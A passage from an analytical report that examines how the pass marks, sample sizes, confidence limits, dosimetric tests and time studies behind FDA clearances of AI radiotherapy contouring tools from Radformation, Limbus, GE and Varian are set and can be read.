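| Radformation AutoContour V3 (MRI) | Fixed mark for small structures | 0.50 | Mean | 0.75 |
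| Limbus Contour (CT) | Published models | 0.41 | Lower confidence bound | 0.75 |
| GE Auto Segmentation (CT) | Separate mark for each organ | 0.78 | Mean | 0.76 |
| Varian AI Contouring (CT) | Score of a reference product | 0.66 | Lower confidence bound | 0.73 |

A lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of the mean that allows for the limited number of test scans. The four companies used different scans and annotators, so the similar means don't prove that the tools are equally accurate. GE's product had the highest mean but was the only one to miss its pass mark. A hospital therefore learns little from a statement that a tool "met its acceptance criteria" unless it also knows the criteria.

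Radformation uses three fixed pass marks for the mean Dice coefficient: 0.80 for large structures, 0.65 for medium ones and 0.50 for small ones. FDA's *AutoContour Model RADAC V5 Traditional 510(k)* shows that the company kept them for new models in version 5, along with a minimum average rating from reviewers. Fixed marks are easy to understand, and they don't fall when a competitor performs badly. A pass shows that average overlap with the chosen annotators exceeded the mark. In its summary for version 3, the company doesn't explain why these marks are safe. As the cube example shows, 0.80 allows a very large error in a large organ.

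The size categories also leave room for discretion. In its internal tests for version 3, Radformation classed one model of the pelvic lymph nodes as large, which set the pass mark at 0.80, and the model scored 0.88. In the external tests, the company classed the same model as medium, which set the pass mark at 0.65, and the model scored 0.79. It would have narrowly failed if it had still been classed as large. The summary in the FDA file gives no reason for the change, which may be a mistake in one of the tables.

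Limbus sets its pass mark by taking the mean Dice coefficient of a published machine-learning model and subtracting one standard deviation. The lower confidence bound for its own tool must reach this mark. This links the mark to what other researchers have achieved on similar anatomy, and a pass shows that the tool is not far behind them. However, the more the published model's results vary, the lower the mark. If two models both average 0.80 but have standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.25, the marks are 0.75 and 0.55.

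The Limbus pass marks range from 0.20 for one bowel model to 0.988 for the brain. Some seem to come from a poor match. Limbus applies a pass mark of 0.389 to all 24 vertebrae from the neck to the lower back, while Radformation requires 0.65 or 0.80. A cube shifted by 61% of its width would score 0.389, so an outline could lie more in the neighbouring vertebra than in the right one and still pass.

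GE sets a separate pass mark for each organ, which can allow for how hard each organ is to see. Innolitics labels each mark "deep learning", "atlas-based" or "estimated", which suggests that GE based many of them on the performance of earlier algorithms of those types. The marks can be demanding, as with 0.94 for the jawbone, or almost meaningless, as with 0.117 for the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. GE's tool reached 0.44 for the chiasm.

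According to the figures on the same page, the mean fell slightly below the mark, by about 0.01 to 0.04, for five of the 40 structures: the brainstem, jawbone, mouth cavity, pituitary gland and the middle part of a throat muscle. GE argued that overall performance was in line with the predicate and other recently cleared products. The FDA cleared the product despite the shortfalls, so the pass mark worked more as a benchmark than as an acceptance criterion.

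### Varian's tests of AI Contouring

Varian tested AI Contouring for non-inferiority, which means checking whether a new product is worse than a reference by more than a margin fixed in advance. According to the FDA summary, a CT structure had to meet at least two of three criteria: non-inferior Dice, non-inferior ASSD and an average user rating of at least 3 out of 4, where 3 means usable with minor edits.

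That summary doesn't state the margins, but Varian's *Traditional 510(k) Submission for syngo.via RT Image Suite VC10* (2026), which covers the reference product, does. The lower confidence bound for Dice must be above the reference mean minus 10%, and the upper bound for ASSD must be below the reference mean plus one standard deviation. If "10%" means 0.10 on the Dice scale, these rules reproduce every pass and fail that Varian lists for AI Contouring's organs. If it meant a tenth of the reference score, some structures that passed would have failed.

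| Structure and measure | Reference mean | Limit under these rules | AI Contouring's confidence bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right coronary artery (CT), Dice | 0.38 | Above 0.28 | 0.24 | Fail |
| Right coronary artery (CT), ASSD | 5.6 mm | Below 11.0 mm | 5.15 mm | Pass |
| Left circumflex artery (CT), Dice | 0.31 | Above 0.21 | 0.25 | Pass |
| Left lower paratracheal nodes (CT), ASSD | 1.4 mm | Below 2.1 mm | 2.06 mm | Pass |
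| Right cornea (MRI), ASSD | 0.60 mm | Below 0.81 mm | 0.83 mm | Fail |

All 29 new CT structures passed on ASSD and 28 passed on Dice. The right coronary artery failed on Dice, with a mean coefficient of 0.27. Varian states that ASSD is the better measure for small organs, which is reasonable, but the artery's ASSD limit of 11 millimetres was very loose. A coronary artery is only a few millimetres wide, so a contour could have missed it along its whole length and still passed. The limit was so high because the reference results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.4 millimetres.

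The artery then needed to pass either the Dice test or the user rating to get its second pass. Varian reports in the syngo.via submission, which gives the same scores for these structures, that every new organ met the criteria. The artery's average user rating must therefore have been at least 3. Neither summary includes the ratings, so a hospital can't see how favourably users rated the artery, the only structure whose outcome on CT depended on their opinion.

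The origin of the reference figures is also unclear. AI Contouring's summary gives syngo.via's mean for this artery as 0.38, but syngo.via's own summary gives 0.27, the same as AI Contouring's score. Varian says that both products use the same algorithms, so identical scores would be expected. The 0.38 may come from the cleared products and scientific papers that the syngo.via submission used as references for new organs. If so, the test compares the shared algorithm with older work and does not show that AI Contouring matches a separate, proven product.

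For organs on MRI, Varian again required each structure to pass two of three tests. All 29 structures passed on Dice. The right cornea failed on ASSD, and the two cochleas had no reference value for it, so these three also depended on unpublished ratings. The reference Dice was 0.5 for all the cochleas, corneas and retinas. This looks more like a pass mark than a measured result, and it equals Radformation's pass mark for small structures. Varian then subtracted the margin, so a Dice of 0.40 was enough to pass.

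For brain metastases, the tool had to pass two tests, with no user rating as an alternative. The mean Dice coefficient per metastasis was 0.74, compared with a reference of 0.79, and its lower bound was 0.72. Sensitivity, the share of metastases found, was 92.5%, compared with a reference of 90.3%, and its lower bound was 85.8%. If the same margins applied, the limits were 0.69 and 80.3%, so the tool passed both tests.

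Neither test penalises the software for outlining something that is not a metastasis. In the syngo.via submission, Varian reports 1.30 such false positives per case, against 0.681 for VBrain, an earlier product for contouring brain tumours. Varian calls the two rates "similar", although the first is almost double the second. A tool could raise its sensitivity by marking more doubtful spots, so a pass mark for sensitivity also needs a limit on false positives.

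Varian also tested whether the CT contours stayed the same when the appearance of the image changed. It varied the contrast and sharpness of scans from 199 patients, then compared the software's new outlines with its outlines on a standard version of the same scan. A structure passed if this agreement was at least as high as the reference Dice for accuracy, so organs that had been outlined less accurately were allowed more variation. The optic chiasm had a reference score of 0.37, so it passed with an agreement of 0.68 between outlines at different contrasts.

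### Comparing the tool with the spread between experts

None of these rules asks whether the tool differs from experts more than they differ from one another. A fifth approach does, and its advocates call a tool that passes "interchangeable" with an expert. It requires several experts to contour the same test scans independently. For each scan, the developer calculates two averages with a distance measure such as ASSD:

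- D(tool, experts) = the mean distance between the tool's contour and each expert's contour.
- D(experts) = the mean distance between the contours of every pair of experts.

The developer then averages the difference D(tool, experts) − D(experts) over all the scans. The tool passes if the upper confidence bound of this average is below a small margin fixed in advance.

Suppose three experts outline a bladder, and the distances between their contours are 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 millimetres, an average of 1.4. The distances between the tool's contour and the experts' are 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 millimetres, an average of 1.3. The difference is −0.1 millimetres, so on this scan the tool agrees with the experts slightly better than they agree with each other. If this holds across enough scans, replacing one of the experts with the tool would not increase disagreement.

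Showing that a confidence bound falls within a set margin supports a stronger claim than finding no statistically significant difference. Limbus cites a study in which, for most structures, Dice scores between its tool and experts did "not significantly" differ from those between experts. A small study can easily fail to detect a real difference. With a margin and a confidence bound, the developer has to show that any difference is within the margin, and a developer with too few scans gets a wide interval and fails.

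An interchangeability test also adapts to the organ, requiring closer agreement for a kidney than for a pancreas, without anyone having to choose a pass mark for each. But where experts barely agree, as with the left anterior descending artery, a tool can pass with contours that nobody should use for planning. A tool can also pass by repeating a mistake that all the experts make.

A consistent bias is a less obvious problem. Suppose that experts place a boundary with independent random errors around the true position, with a standard deviation of σ. The average squared distance between two experts is then 2σ². If the tool has its own random error with a standard deviation of τ and also places the boundary a fixed distance b too far out, its average squared distance from an expert is σ² + τ² + b². With no extra margin, the tool passes whenever

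τ² + b² ≤ σ²

A tool with no random error can therefore be wrong by as much as the experts' standard deviation in every patient. If σ is 3 millimetres, it could always place the front wall of the rectum 3 millimetres too far back and still pass. Experts' errors vary between experts and patients, but the tool would repeat its error throughout the hospital. Developers who use this rule should also report the average signed error, which shows whether the tool tends to draw too far in or too far out.

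The main practical obstacle is the cost of the extra annotation, so a developer could limit this comparison to the structures where errors would matter most.

### How pass marks carry old weaknesses forward

A pass mark based on earlier products, like a comparison with a predicate, can only show that a new tool is about as good as those products. A tool far worse than the one GE built would still have passed GE's mark of 0.117 for the optic chiasm.

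Non-inferiority margins can also add up over successive products. VBrain had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.79 for brain tumours, and Varian's products were cleared with 0.74 for metastases. If the next company used Varian's score as its reference with the same margin of 0.10, the lower bound for its product's score would only have to exceed 0.64. If that product scored 0.66, the limit for its successor would be 0.56. The last product could be much worse than the first even though each was within the margin of the one before. Companies can prevent this by always comparing new products with the best earlier one, or by adding a fixed minimum score.

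Updates can also carry forward weaknesses in the models they reuse. Version 5 of Radformation's AutoContour included some models unchanged from Limbus Contour. According to the FDA file, the company tested these by comparing their output in AutoContour with their output in the Limbus software, using Dice and the Hausdorff distance. This is a sensible way to check that moving the models to a new program didn't change their output. But a model that draws the same wrong boundary in both programs gets a perfect score, so the evidence for its accuracy still comes from the original tests and their pass marks.

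Averaging across organs can also hide a decline. Innolitics lists an accuracy requirement for MRI contouring in one version of AI-Rad Companion Organs RT, which is from the same product line as AI Contouring's predicate. This version's average Dice over all organs had to be at least equivalent to its predicate's overall accuracy, so a better bladder model could offset a worse model of a smaller organ. Innolitics' *MR Contour DL* compares results organ by organ, which shows such losses. GE's MRI product matched or improved on its predicate's HD95 in 24 of 28 organs and did worse in the other four. GE also required a mean reader score of at least 3.0 for each organ, and all of them met it.

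The AI-Rad product also had to meet a second criterion, which did not depend on any predecessor. The software had to fail on fewer than 15% of cases for each organ. A limit on failures protects individual patients in a way that a mean cannot, if the developer defines failure strictly. Even so, a 15% limit would allow about one patient in seven to have a failed contour of a given organ.

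## Testing on independent cases and reading the results

Whether a tool reaches its pass mark depends partly on which scans the developer tests it on and how many. A weak model can pass a small test by luck. The companies Radformation and GE have published enough figures in their US clearance summaries for a reader to recalculate some of their results, and several look less certain after recalculation.

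### Keeping the test scans separate

The developer should first assign each patient, with all of their scans, to either training or testing. A man with prostate cancer may have one planning scan in March and another in April because he has lost weight. If the first is used for training and the second for testing, the model is tested on a patient whose anatomy it has already learned from. Randomly dividing individual slices between the two sets is worse, because neighbouring slices of one scan look almost the same.

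Testing on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data is stricter, and the FDA draft guidance gives test data from "completely different clinical sites" as an example of independence. If one hospital tells every patient to arrive with a full bladder, a model trained there may learn to rely on the bladder being large and round. This mistake will go unnoticed in new patients from the same hospital but show up in patients from a hospital that scans with the bladder empty.

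Developers also have to work without access to the test scans, because each time they adjust the model after seeing test results, they fit it a little more closely to those scans. Both this and cleaning up the test set can make the tool seem more accurate than it would be in real use. The FDA accepts that developers may remove incorrect or incomplete data before training, but it wants them to process test data only in ways that match real use, and to justify any exclusions. If a company drops scans with streaks from metal hip implants, for example, its test won't show how well the tool works on patients with those implants.

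Radformation ran two rounds of tests on version 3 of AutoContour, which was cleared in April 2023. The first round used scans that the company had held back from training. Its CT scans came from one model of scanner, a Philips Big Bore, according to the summary on the FDA website. The second round used CT scans from public research collections that the company had not used for training. This design is sensible because the second round can reveal whether the tool's performance depends on the first round's scanner.

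The MRI results are harder to interpret. Radformation describes different patients and scanners for the two rounds, but for each of the 11 structures it reports the same mean and standard deviation in both, to two decimal places. Results from two groups of patients would almost never match this closely, so somebody probably copied one table into the other. A hospital can't tell which round the figures belong to.

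### Covering the patients the tool will meet

Half of the patients whose scans were used for AutoContour's CT models were over 70, and only 6.5% were 50 or younger. 84% were White and 12.8% were Black. A test set of 50 scans with these proportions would include scans from about six Black patients, three patients aged 31 to 50 and probably nobody under 31. It may represent the patients at a radiotherapy clinic, but it would provide almost no evidence of how well the models perform on young adults.

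The intended use should determine which patients are included in the test, so the manufacturer has to state it consistently. Innolitics' *AutoContour (RADAC V5)* (2026) shows that, for version 5 of the same product, the manufacturer ticked only adults aged 22 and over on the FDA's form. In its comparison with the predicate, however, it gave the target population as any patient type with a suitable scan. A hospital that treats teenagers should rely on the age range on the form.

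GE tested its CT tool on a wider range of equipment. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, it used 302 scans from nine sources in North America, Europe and Asia, made on several manufacturers' scanners. The patients included 160 men, 87 women and 55 people whose sex GE did not know because the hospitals had anonymised the scans.

Consecutive patients from a clinic show how the tool will perform in ordinary practice, but few of them have difficult anatomy. If the developer adds more of these cases, the overall average no longer describes any real clinic. In an invented example, a tool has a mean Dice coefficient of 0.90 in men without hip implants and 0.60 in men with them. Among 100 consecutive patients, five have implants, and the overall mean is 0.885. The developer then adds 45 more men with implants, and the mean falls to 0.797. With a pass mark of 0.80, the tool passes the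 first test and fails the second. The developer can avoid this by reporting results for the consecutive patients and the added cases separately.

Version 5 of AutoContour has models for men with gel between the prostate and rectum. Models trained on scans without the gel have trouble with these patients. Radformation gathered scans of such men from several institutions, including some in Australia. According to the summary on the FDA website, the rectum model for one brand of gel had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.95 in the external test, which had only five cases.

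Before seeing any results, developers should name the subgroups they will examine, choosing those where they have reason to expect a difference. If they search 20 subgroups afterwards, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the tool works equally well in all of them. Reporting only the favourable results can hide a real problem.

GE states that its tool performed consistently across scanner makers, slice spacings, sexes and regions, but it gives no figures for these groups. The 302 scans yielded 2,552 contours for 40 structures, or about 64 per structure. If an organ's scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 and a third of its contours came from each continent, the difference in average score between two continents would be uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction. GE could have missed a gap of that size, so its statement is weak evidence that no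 gap exists.

### How many scans are enough

The number of scans needed depends on how much the scores vary and how close the tool is to its pass mark. The standard deviation (SD) describes the spread of scores between patients. The uncertainty of the mean is smaller, because high and low scores partly cancel out:

standard error = SD / √n

where n is the number of patients. The one-sided 95% lower confidence limit for the mean is then

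lower limit = mean − 1.645 × SD / √n

With fewer than about 30 patients, the multiplier should be larger than 1.645, because the SD is itself uncertain. If the developer wants an 80% chance that this limit will clear the pass mark, the number of patients needed is roughly

n = 6.2 × (SD / gap)²

where the gap is the distance between the tool's true mean and the mark.

| SD of the scores | Patients needed if the true mean is 0.05 above the mark | Patients needed if it is 0.02 above |
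|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | About 25 | About 155 |
| 0.20 | About 100 | About 620 |
| 0.30 | About 220 | About 1,400 |

Fifty scans can therefore be plenty for an easy organ but far too few for a difficult one. A claim about a subgroup needs the full required number of patients from that subgroup. If one man in 20 has the gel and the developer needs 100 such men, finding them among consecutive patients would take about 2,000 scans, so it makes more sense to seek them out.

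The formula is valid only if each patient adds independent information, but patients at the same hospital share scanners, protocols and staff. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between hospitals. With 20 patients at each of five hospitals and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, and the 100 patients count as about 34. Adding 20 patients from a sixth hospital would help more than adding 20 from the first five.

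Rare failures need a separate calculation. If a developer sees no failures in n patients, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A tool with no failures in 50 patients could therefore still fail in about one patient in 17.

### Means that pass and limits that don't

The sigmoid colon is the S-shaped last bend of the bowel before the rectum. In the first round of tests for version 3, Radformation's model for it had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.66 in 98 cases, just above the pass mark of 0.65. The standard deviation was 0.28, and the company printed 0.20 in a column headed "Lower Bound 95% Confidence Interval".

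A reader could easily take this to mean that the true average might be as low as 0.20. In fact the figure matches the mean minus 1.645 SDs, without the division by √n, so it describes single patients. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one patient in 20 would fall below it. The lower limit for the mean is much higher:

0.66 − 1.645 × 0.28 / √98 = 0.61

The mean exceeds 0.65, which is all Radformation had promised, so the model met the company's criterion. But the lower confidence limit is below 0.65, so the result doesn't establish that the average over all future patients would exceed that value. With the same mean and SD, the lower limit would reach 0.65 only with about 2,100 cases. The external test had the same weakness, with a mean of 0.68 in 40 cases and a lower limit of 0.63.

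GE's limits seem to describe the mean, since they lie close to it even for organs that are hard to outline. Its bladder model had a mean of 81.5%, above the criterion of 80%, but a lower limit of 78.3%. The models for both eyes and the left lung also passed on the mean but not on the lower limit, though the left lung's limit fell short by only 0.02 percentage points. Five other structures missed their criteria on the mean. If GE had applied its criteria to the lower limit, as Limbus and Varian did, 31 of its 40 structures would have passed.

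Researchers often leave out confidence intervals. *Confidence Intervals Uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that a new method's apparent lead over older ones was due to chance. The estimate was above 5% in 53% of the segmentation papers. Pass marks that companies take from published averages can therefore be as uncertain as the results themselves.

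### AutoContour version 5

The FDA cleared version 5 in March 2026. It has 420 models for CT and 62 for MRI, up from 260 and 35 in version 4. Radformation again published bounds that mostly describe single cases rather than the mean. The table compares some of them with the lower limit for the mean, calculated with the larger multiplier that small samples need.

| Model and test | Cases | Mean Dice | SD | Pass mark | Printed "lower bound" | Lower limit for the mean |
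|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left coronary artery, internal | 45 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| Left coronary artery, external | 18 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Right ischium (a pelvic bone), internal | 4 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Pituitary gland on CT, external | 18 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

The bound of −0.11 for the left coronary artery is impossible, because a Dice coefficient can't be negative. The calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, which these can't have done. They must have been spread widely between good and very poor. For example, 15 cases with a score of 0 and 30 with a score of 0.75 would give the mean and SD that Radformation printed. Radformation's rule also required the mean to exceed the mark. The printed mean equals the mark, but it is rounded, so it doesn't show whether the rule was met.

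The external test of this artery is reassuring, since even the lower limit for the mean is above the required mark. Outside experts gave these contours an average of 4.35 out of 5. However, the test covered only 18 scans, compared with 39 or 40 for the other coronary arteries, and the company doesn't explain the difference. If the testers left out scans on which the artery was hard to see, the external score would be too high.

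The models for the right ischium and the pelvic bone marrow, and the one model for the heart and pulmonary artery, each had only four internal test cases. If a model fails in one patient in ten, a test of four patients has a 66% chance of missing the problem. Most of the evidence for these models comes from the external tests, which had 20 to 41 cases and means of 0.94 to 0.98. The right ischium has the same internal mean and SD as the left, which had 50 test cases, so its figure of four may be a clerical error.

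Radformation's tables show two CT structures and two MRI structures below the passing threshold on the external Dice test, although the company reports that every CT structure passed and one MRI structure failed.

| Structure | Scan | Cases | Mean Dice | Pass mark | Average expert rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal canal, for brachytherapy | CT | 20 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 4.3 |
| Tentorium (a membrane in the brain) | CT | 22 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 4.3 |
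| Bladder trigone (the lower back part of the bladder) | MRI | 45 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Bowel, for brachytherapy | MRI | 7 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 3.9 |

The anal canal's classification may be another clerical error, because elsewhere in the same document Radformation classes it as a medium structure, with a pass mark of 0.65. The tentorium counts as small on MRI, and the CT model would have passed too with the mark for small structures. The trigone is medium in both tables, so inconsistent classification does not explain why it missed the pass mark by 0.09 in the largest of the four tests.

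Radformation lists the models for the 24 individual vertebrae among those whose training data and output it had updated, yet their internal results are identical to those of version 3, including the number of training scans. Radformation may have carried over the old figures. The external results did change, so they are a better guide to the new version.

### What an average can hide

A larger sample makes the mean more certain, but it doesn't show the results for individual patients. For example, in the external test of version 3, the eighth thoracic vertebra had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.79, an SD of 0.33 and an expert rating of 4.7. With 27 cases, the lower limit for the mean was 0.68, so the model would have passed even the stricter test against its mark of 0.65.

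Yet if 23 of the 27 had scored 0.93 and the other four had scored 0, the mean and SD would have been almost exactly what Radformation reported. Other combinations are possible, but in this example the contour would have missed the vertebra entirely in about one patient in seven.

The external SDs support the suspicion that the software sometimes misnumbered vertebrae. They were 0.05 to 0.13 for the top three thoracic vertebrae but about 0.3 for the seventh to the eleventh. Counting is harder in the middle of the back, where a scan may show neither the neck nor the pelvis, and one miscount shifts every label below it. In the internal test, which used scans the company had held back, the eighth vertebra averaged 0.96 with an SD of 0.14, so the problem was largely hidden until the external test. In version 5, the external SD for this vertebra was still 0.34.

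If the experts rated all 27 contours, their average of 4.7 means they gave at most two a 1, the score for a contour that needs redrawing completely. So they can't have given a 1 to all four contours in the example. This would make sense if they overlooked the numbering.

An average rating, like an average Dice coefficient, can hide poor contours. A model passed with an average of at least 3, so it could pass with half its contours perfect and the other half useless. In version 5, the updated pituitary model passed with 3.1, but this average doesn't show how many of its contours the experts would have redrawn.

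GE had three practitioners rate its contours without seeing one another's ratings. But the company published only the conclusion that the contours were adequate for planning, not the scores, so a hospital can learn less from GE's ratings than from Radformation's.

Both companies could also have reported how many contours received each rating and how many fell below a minimum Dice coefficient set in advance. For the eighth vertebra, reporting that four of 27 contours had failed would be more useful to a clinic than the mean, the SD and the rating together.

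### The defence that contours are only drafts

Manufacturers can reply that this is too much to expect of a first draft. The FDA cleared AutoContour to assist treatment planners, who can change any contour before using it. GE's indications make the user responsible for checking and correcting both contours and labels. Staff then lose the time it takes to redraw a poor contour, but a tool that saves ten minutes on most patients can be worthwhile even if they have to start again on a few. Radformation argues similarly for the bowel in brachytherapy, the one MRI structure it admits failed, saying that the average rating of 3.9 "demonstrates the clinical effectiveness of this model".

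Human review works best for obvious failures. If the software draws nothing where the left coronary artery should be, the planner can see that at once and draw the artery by hand. A low Dice coefficient caused by a few complete misses may therefore be less dangerous than a higher one caused by small errors in every patient.

Human review works much less well for a mislabelled vertebra. A neat outline with the wrong number looks correct, so the planner has to count along the spine to find the mistake. If independent experts asked to judge the contours overlooked such errors, a planner with a full list of patients may do so too. Neither company's Dice scores or ratings measure how often reviewers catch errors.

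The defence that planners can edit the draft would also excuse any score, so no model would ever fail and the company would have no reason to set a pass mark. Planners can only check a draft efficiently if they know where it tends to go wrong, so a company that relies on them to correct its tool's errors has all the more reason to publish how often the tool fails on each structure, and in which patients.

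## Testing the effect on treatment, measurements and time

A planner who corrects a draft contour has to decide which errors are worth fixing. That depends on how an error changes the patient's dose or, for a measurement tool, whether it changes the doctor's decision. Geometric scores measure neither effect, so both need separate tests, as does the claim that a tool saves time.

### Why a good outline can give a bad plan

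Geometric scores don't reflect where an error lies, so they can be a poor guide to dose. The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) cites an analysis of the HaN-Seg challenge, in which research groups competed to outline organs in the head and neck. The analysis found no clear correlation between the algorithms' geometric accuracy and their compliance with dose limits.

The stray piece of target in the French accident is a published case of a tiny error that mattered, but other differences have had little effect. EMJ's *AI Autocontouring Tool Shows Promise in Prostate Cancer Radiotherapy Planning* summarises a 2025 study in which Dinç and colleagues tested the contouring algorithm DirectORGANS in prostate cancer. Using the algorithm's outlines of the surrounding organs made no significant difference to the dose those organs received, but differences in the outline of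 the prostate itself affected how evenly and closely the dose covered the target.

The researchers conclude that the algorithm can safely contour the surrounding organs "without adjustment". This goes too far, because one patient's rectum can receive too much radiation even when the average difference isn't significant.

### How a dosimetric test works

A dosimetric test asks what would have happened to the patient if nobody had corrected the contour. For organs at risk, it runs as follows:

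1. The researchers choose patients whose reference contours experts drew without seeing the tool's output. They use the same target in every plan, so that only the organ contours differ.
2. They make a treatment plan with the tool's contours and the usual dose limits.
3. They leave the beams as they are, lay the reference contours over the calculated dose, and work out how much each reference organ receives.
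4. They record every limit that the plan meets on the tool's contour but breaks on the reference contour.
5. They repeat the test with plans based on a second expert's contours. This shows how many limits would break through ordinary disagreement between experts.

The invented example below shows two errors in one man with prostate cancer. The limits apply to the share of each organ that receives 70 gray or more.

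| | Rectum | Bladder |
|---|---|---|
| Reference volume | 60 ml | 200 ml |
| Part the tool leaves out | 3 ml strip beside the prostate, all above 70 gray | 40 ml at the top, all at a low dose |
| Dice coefficient | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Dose limit | At most 15% of the organ | At most 25% of the organ |
| Result on the tool's contour | 8 of 57 ml, or 14.0% (pass) | 30 of 160 ml, or 18.8% (pass) |
| Result on the reference contour | 11 of 60 ml, or 18.3% (fail) | 30 of 200 ml, or 15.0% (pass) |

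The bladder error is 13 times larger than the rectum error but does no harm. It makes the plan look slightly worse than it is, because including the missing part of the bladder would lower the percentage. The rectum contour has a much better Dice score, but it makes the plan appear to meet a limit that it breaks.

Researchers sometimes take the plan that the hospital made from manual contours, lay the tool's contours over it and compare the doses. This is quicker, but it can miss the error in the rectum. The manual contours included the whole rectum, so the plan may already protect the strip that the tool leaves out.

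To test a target contour, researchers plan the treatment on the tool's contour and check how much of the reference target receives, say, 95% of the prescribed dose. They need to keep the planning method constant, because two planners can produce different plans from identical contours. Ideally they run the test twice, first with the contours from before review and then with the reviewed ones. The first run shows how much harm an error could do if the reviewer missed it, and the second shows how much harm remains after review in practice.

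A dosimetric test can only be as good as its reference contours, and its results apply to a particular treatment technique. A plan with wide margins and gentle dose gradients may tolerate a contouring error that would matter in high-precision radiotherapy. Organs also move between sessions, so the planned dose is an estimate of the dose the patient receives.

Many developers do not test how their tools affect treatment. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviews 13 studies of tools that use prompts to outline target volumes. All 13 reported Dice coefficients, but none assessed dose. The review argues that treatment plans based on the tools' contours should be clinically indistinguishable from plans based on manual contours.

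### Measurements near a treatment threshold

The Dice coefficient is also a poor measure of volume error. If the tool's outline contains the whole reference and extends beyond it, a Dice coefficient of 0.95 means the volume is 10.5% too large. An outline with the correct volume can get the same score if it is shifted sideways.

The usual test, which the statisticians Bland and Altman popularised, compares the measurements directly. For each patient, the researchers subtract the expert's value from the software's. They then calculate

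bias = mean of the differences

limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × SD of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between the two limits.

In this example with invented figures, a surgeon plans to remove part of a liver and wants to leave at least 400 millilitres. In ten earlier patients, the software's estimates of the remaining volume differed from an expert's by +5, +35, −10, +20, +45, +15, −5, +30, +25 and +40 millilitres. The bias is +20 millilitres and the standard deviation is 18.7 millilitres, so the limits of agreement are −17 and +57 millilitres.

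Suppose the software reports 430 millilitres for a new patient, which is above the 400-millilitre safety threshold. Subtracting the bias gives a best estimate of 410, but an expert's measurement could plausibly be anywhere from 373 to 447, with roughly a 30% chance of being below 400. Correcting the bias doesn't narrow this range, because the error varies between patients. The whole range would be above the threshold only if the software reported about 457 millilitres or more. For a patient with 700 millilitres left, the same error wouldn't affect the decision.

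Ten patients are too few to estimate the limits precisely. Each limit is uncertain by more than 20 millilitres in either direction, and even with 100 patients it would be uncertain by about 6 millilitres. The researchers should also check whether the error grows with organ size and, if it does, express the limits as percentages.

Companies often report the correlation between the software's measurements and the expert's, which can hide measurement errors. Software that overestimated every volume by exactly 20% would still have a perfect correlation.

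Comparing two visits requires a different figure, the amount the result varies when the patient hasn't changed. If repeated measurements of one patient have a standard deviation of 15 millilitres, two measurements will differ by more than 42 millilitres (2.77 × 15) only about one time in 20. A smaller change between visits could easily be measurement error.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on quantitative imaging recommends that manufacturers specify how well each measurement performs and supply data showing that the device meets the specification. It also recommends giving users enough information to obtain and interpret the value correctly. For the liver tool, the surgeon would need the limits of agreement as well as the mean error of 20 millilitres. The precision study in the agency's 2025 draft guidance would supply the figure needed to compare measurements from different visits. Neither document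 sets a general limit on acceptable error, and one limit could hardly suit both liver volume before surgery and an ejection fraction near 35%.

### How much time the tools save

Prospective studies of contouring time are easier to find than those of dose. In a blinded trial from 2023, *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk*, the researchers used 20 existing head and neck scans. For each scan, they randomly chose one oncologist to revise the model's contours and another to revise contours drawn by a dosimetry assistant. Neither knew where the contours came from.

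*A prospective multicenter trial of deep learning auto-segmentation for organs at risk* (2026) is far larger but not randomised. At five centres, 37 physicians outlined organs in the chest with and without the iCurveE model. *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, a prospective cohort study from 2024, used junior oncologists' manual contours as the comparison. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* timed work on organs in the head and neck, and *Deep learning-assisted interactive contouring of lung cancer* timed work on lung tumours.

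| What clinicians outlined | Design | By hand | With AI | Correction included in the AI time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 head and neck organs | Randomised and blinded, 20 patients | 3.4 hours, including revision | 0.7 hours | Yes |
| 11 chest organs | Prospective, 500 patients | 55 minutes (median) | 10 minutes (median) | Yes |
| Organs at risk after lung surgery | Prospective, three centres | 30.7 minutes | 13.4 minutes | Yes |
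| Target after lung surgery | The same study | 12.4 minutes | 7.1 minutes | Yes |
| 10 head and neck organs | Comparison with manual contouring | 21.2 minutes | 9.3 minutes | Yes |
| Lung tumour | Comparison with manual contouring | 22 minutes | 19 minutes | Yes, clinicians worked with the tool throughout |

For the ten head and neck organs, the software alone took 20 seconds, a time saving of 98%. Including the time to check and adjust the contours reduced the saving to 56%.

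It also matters whose time the tool saves. In the randomised trial, the dosimetry assistant accounted for 2.3 of the 3.4 hours. The oncologist's revision time fell from 1.1 hours to 0.7, a useful saving but much smaller than the total. For targets, the tool saved only three to five minutes per patient, presumably because the oncologist still has to think about where the cancer may have spread.

The 45-minute saving for chest organs depends heavily on the manual time of 55 minutes, which is much longer than the 31 minutes in the lung surgery study. Physicians who know they are in a trial may draw more carefully than they would in routine work. A hospital should therefore compare the tool with its own manual times.

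Consistency also improved. In the 500-patient study, the mean Dice coefficient was 0.902 for AI-assisted contours and 0.857 for manual ones, and performance varied less between centres and between physicians. The gain in accuracy is convincing only if the experts drew the reference contours without the model's help. The lung tumour study provides some evidence that clinicians can agree more closely without all copying the software's mistakes, because the group's consensus contour was similar with and without the tool. Variation fell most where clinicians had disagreed most.

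### Minutes saved and days waited

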